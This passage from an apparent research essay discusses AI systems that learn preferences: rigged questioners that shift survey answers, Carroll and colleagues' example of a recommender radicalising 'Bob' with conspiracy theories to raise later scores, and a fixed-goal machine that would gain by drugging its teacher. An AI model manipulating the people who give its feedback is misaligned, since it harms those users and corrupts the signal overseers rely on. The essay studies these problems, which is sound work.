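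A split ballot would also miss the questioner in the earlier example that raised support from 50% to 70% by matching wordings to people. The definition of unriggable would catch it because it covers every policy. To measure the effect, auditors would need to compare the system's chosen questions with randomly drawn ones for a sample of its users. The adaptive questioner CAPE does almost as well with random questions, so such a check might reduce quality very little.

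The third difference is that a sponsor has to convince somebody else with the figure, while a learner acts on the answer directly. Legislators, reporters or a judge may doubt the sponsor's figure, or a rival may pay for another poll. A learner may act on the same person's answers many times a day, so that a gain too small to matter in a published poll adds up. Its actions can also change the person, so that later answers appear to confirm the first one.

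### Goals that change when someone asks

The definitions of riggable and uninfluenceable concern what the learner concludes, but they do not settle what should count when the person's wishes change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by letting the way a person scores outcomes change in response to what the machine does.

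In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and scores the experience at −100, but once they have changed him, he scores it at 100. A system that maximizes the sum of his scores at each moment will keep showing them to him if there are more than two rounds, because the later scores outweigh the first. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks implicitly maximize this kind of sum. Using Bob's original preferences instead solves the problem if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts out as a believer, then under that rule the system should keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

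Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings. One of the cautious options accepts only policies that are at least as good as inaction by the standards of every version of the person. *Constructive Alignment* objects that doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed it would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive answer exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do so.

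Armstrong's strawberry example raises a similar difficulty. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people would not mind a machine that gently argued for trying them. If the same machine offered heroin, the person might come to want that too. The two cases have the same mathematical form, so telling them apart requires a human judgment about which kinds of change are acceptable.

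Even an uninfluenceable goal can leave people open to manipulation. A comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a machine whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing the machine does can alter that goal, so it passes both of Armstrong and colleagues' tests, yet it would gain by drugging the teacher. A survey learner with a fixed goal of high satisfaction scores could also pass both tests while manipulating the people who give the scores.

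The counterfactual remedy has the same problem with people who have no preference yet. Without examples, the shoppers who got stuck on necklines would have said little of use, so a default of silence would leave the system with nothing to act on. The designers would have to choose a default way of helping, such as a standard set of pictures. *Constructive Alignment* leaves room for this choice because it separates the machine's actions from the structure of the interaction, which designers and institutions set. Survey rules could apply to that structure and fix the list of questions and the examples that go with them. But the framework also lets the machine predict how each presentation will affect people, so it can still choose the question on the list that suits it best.
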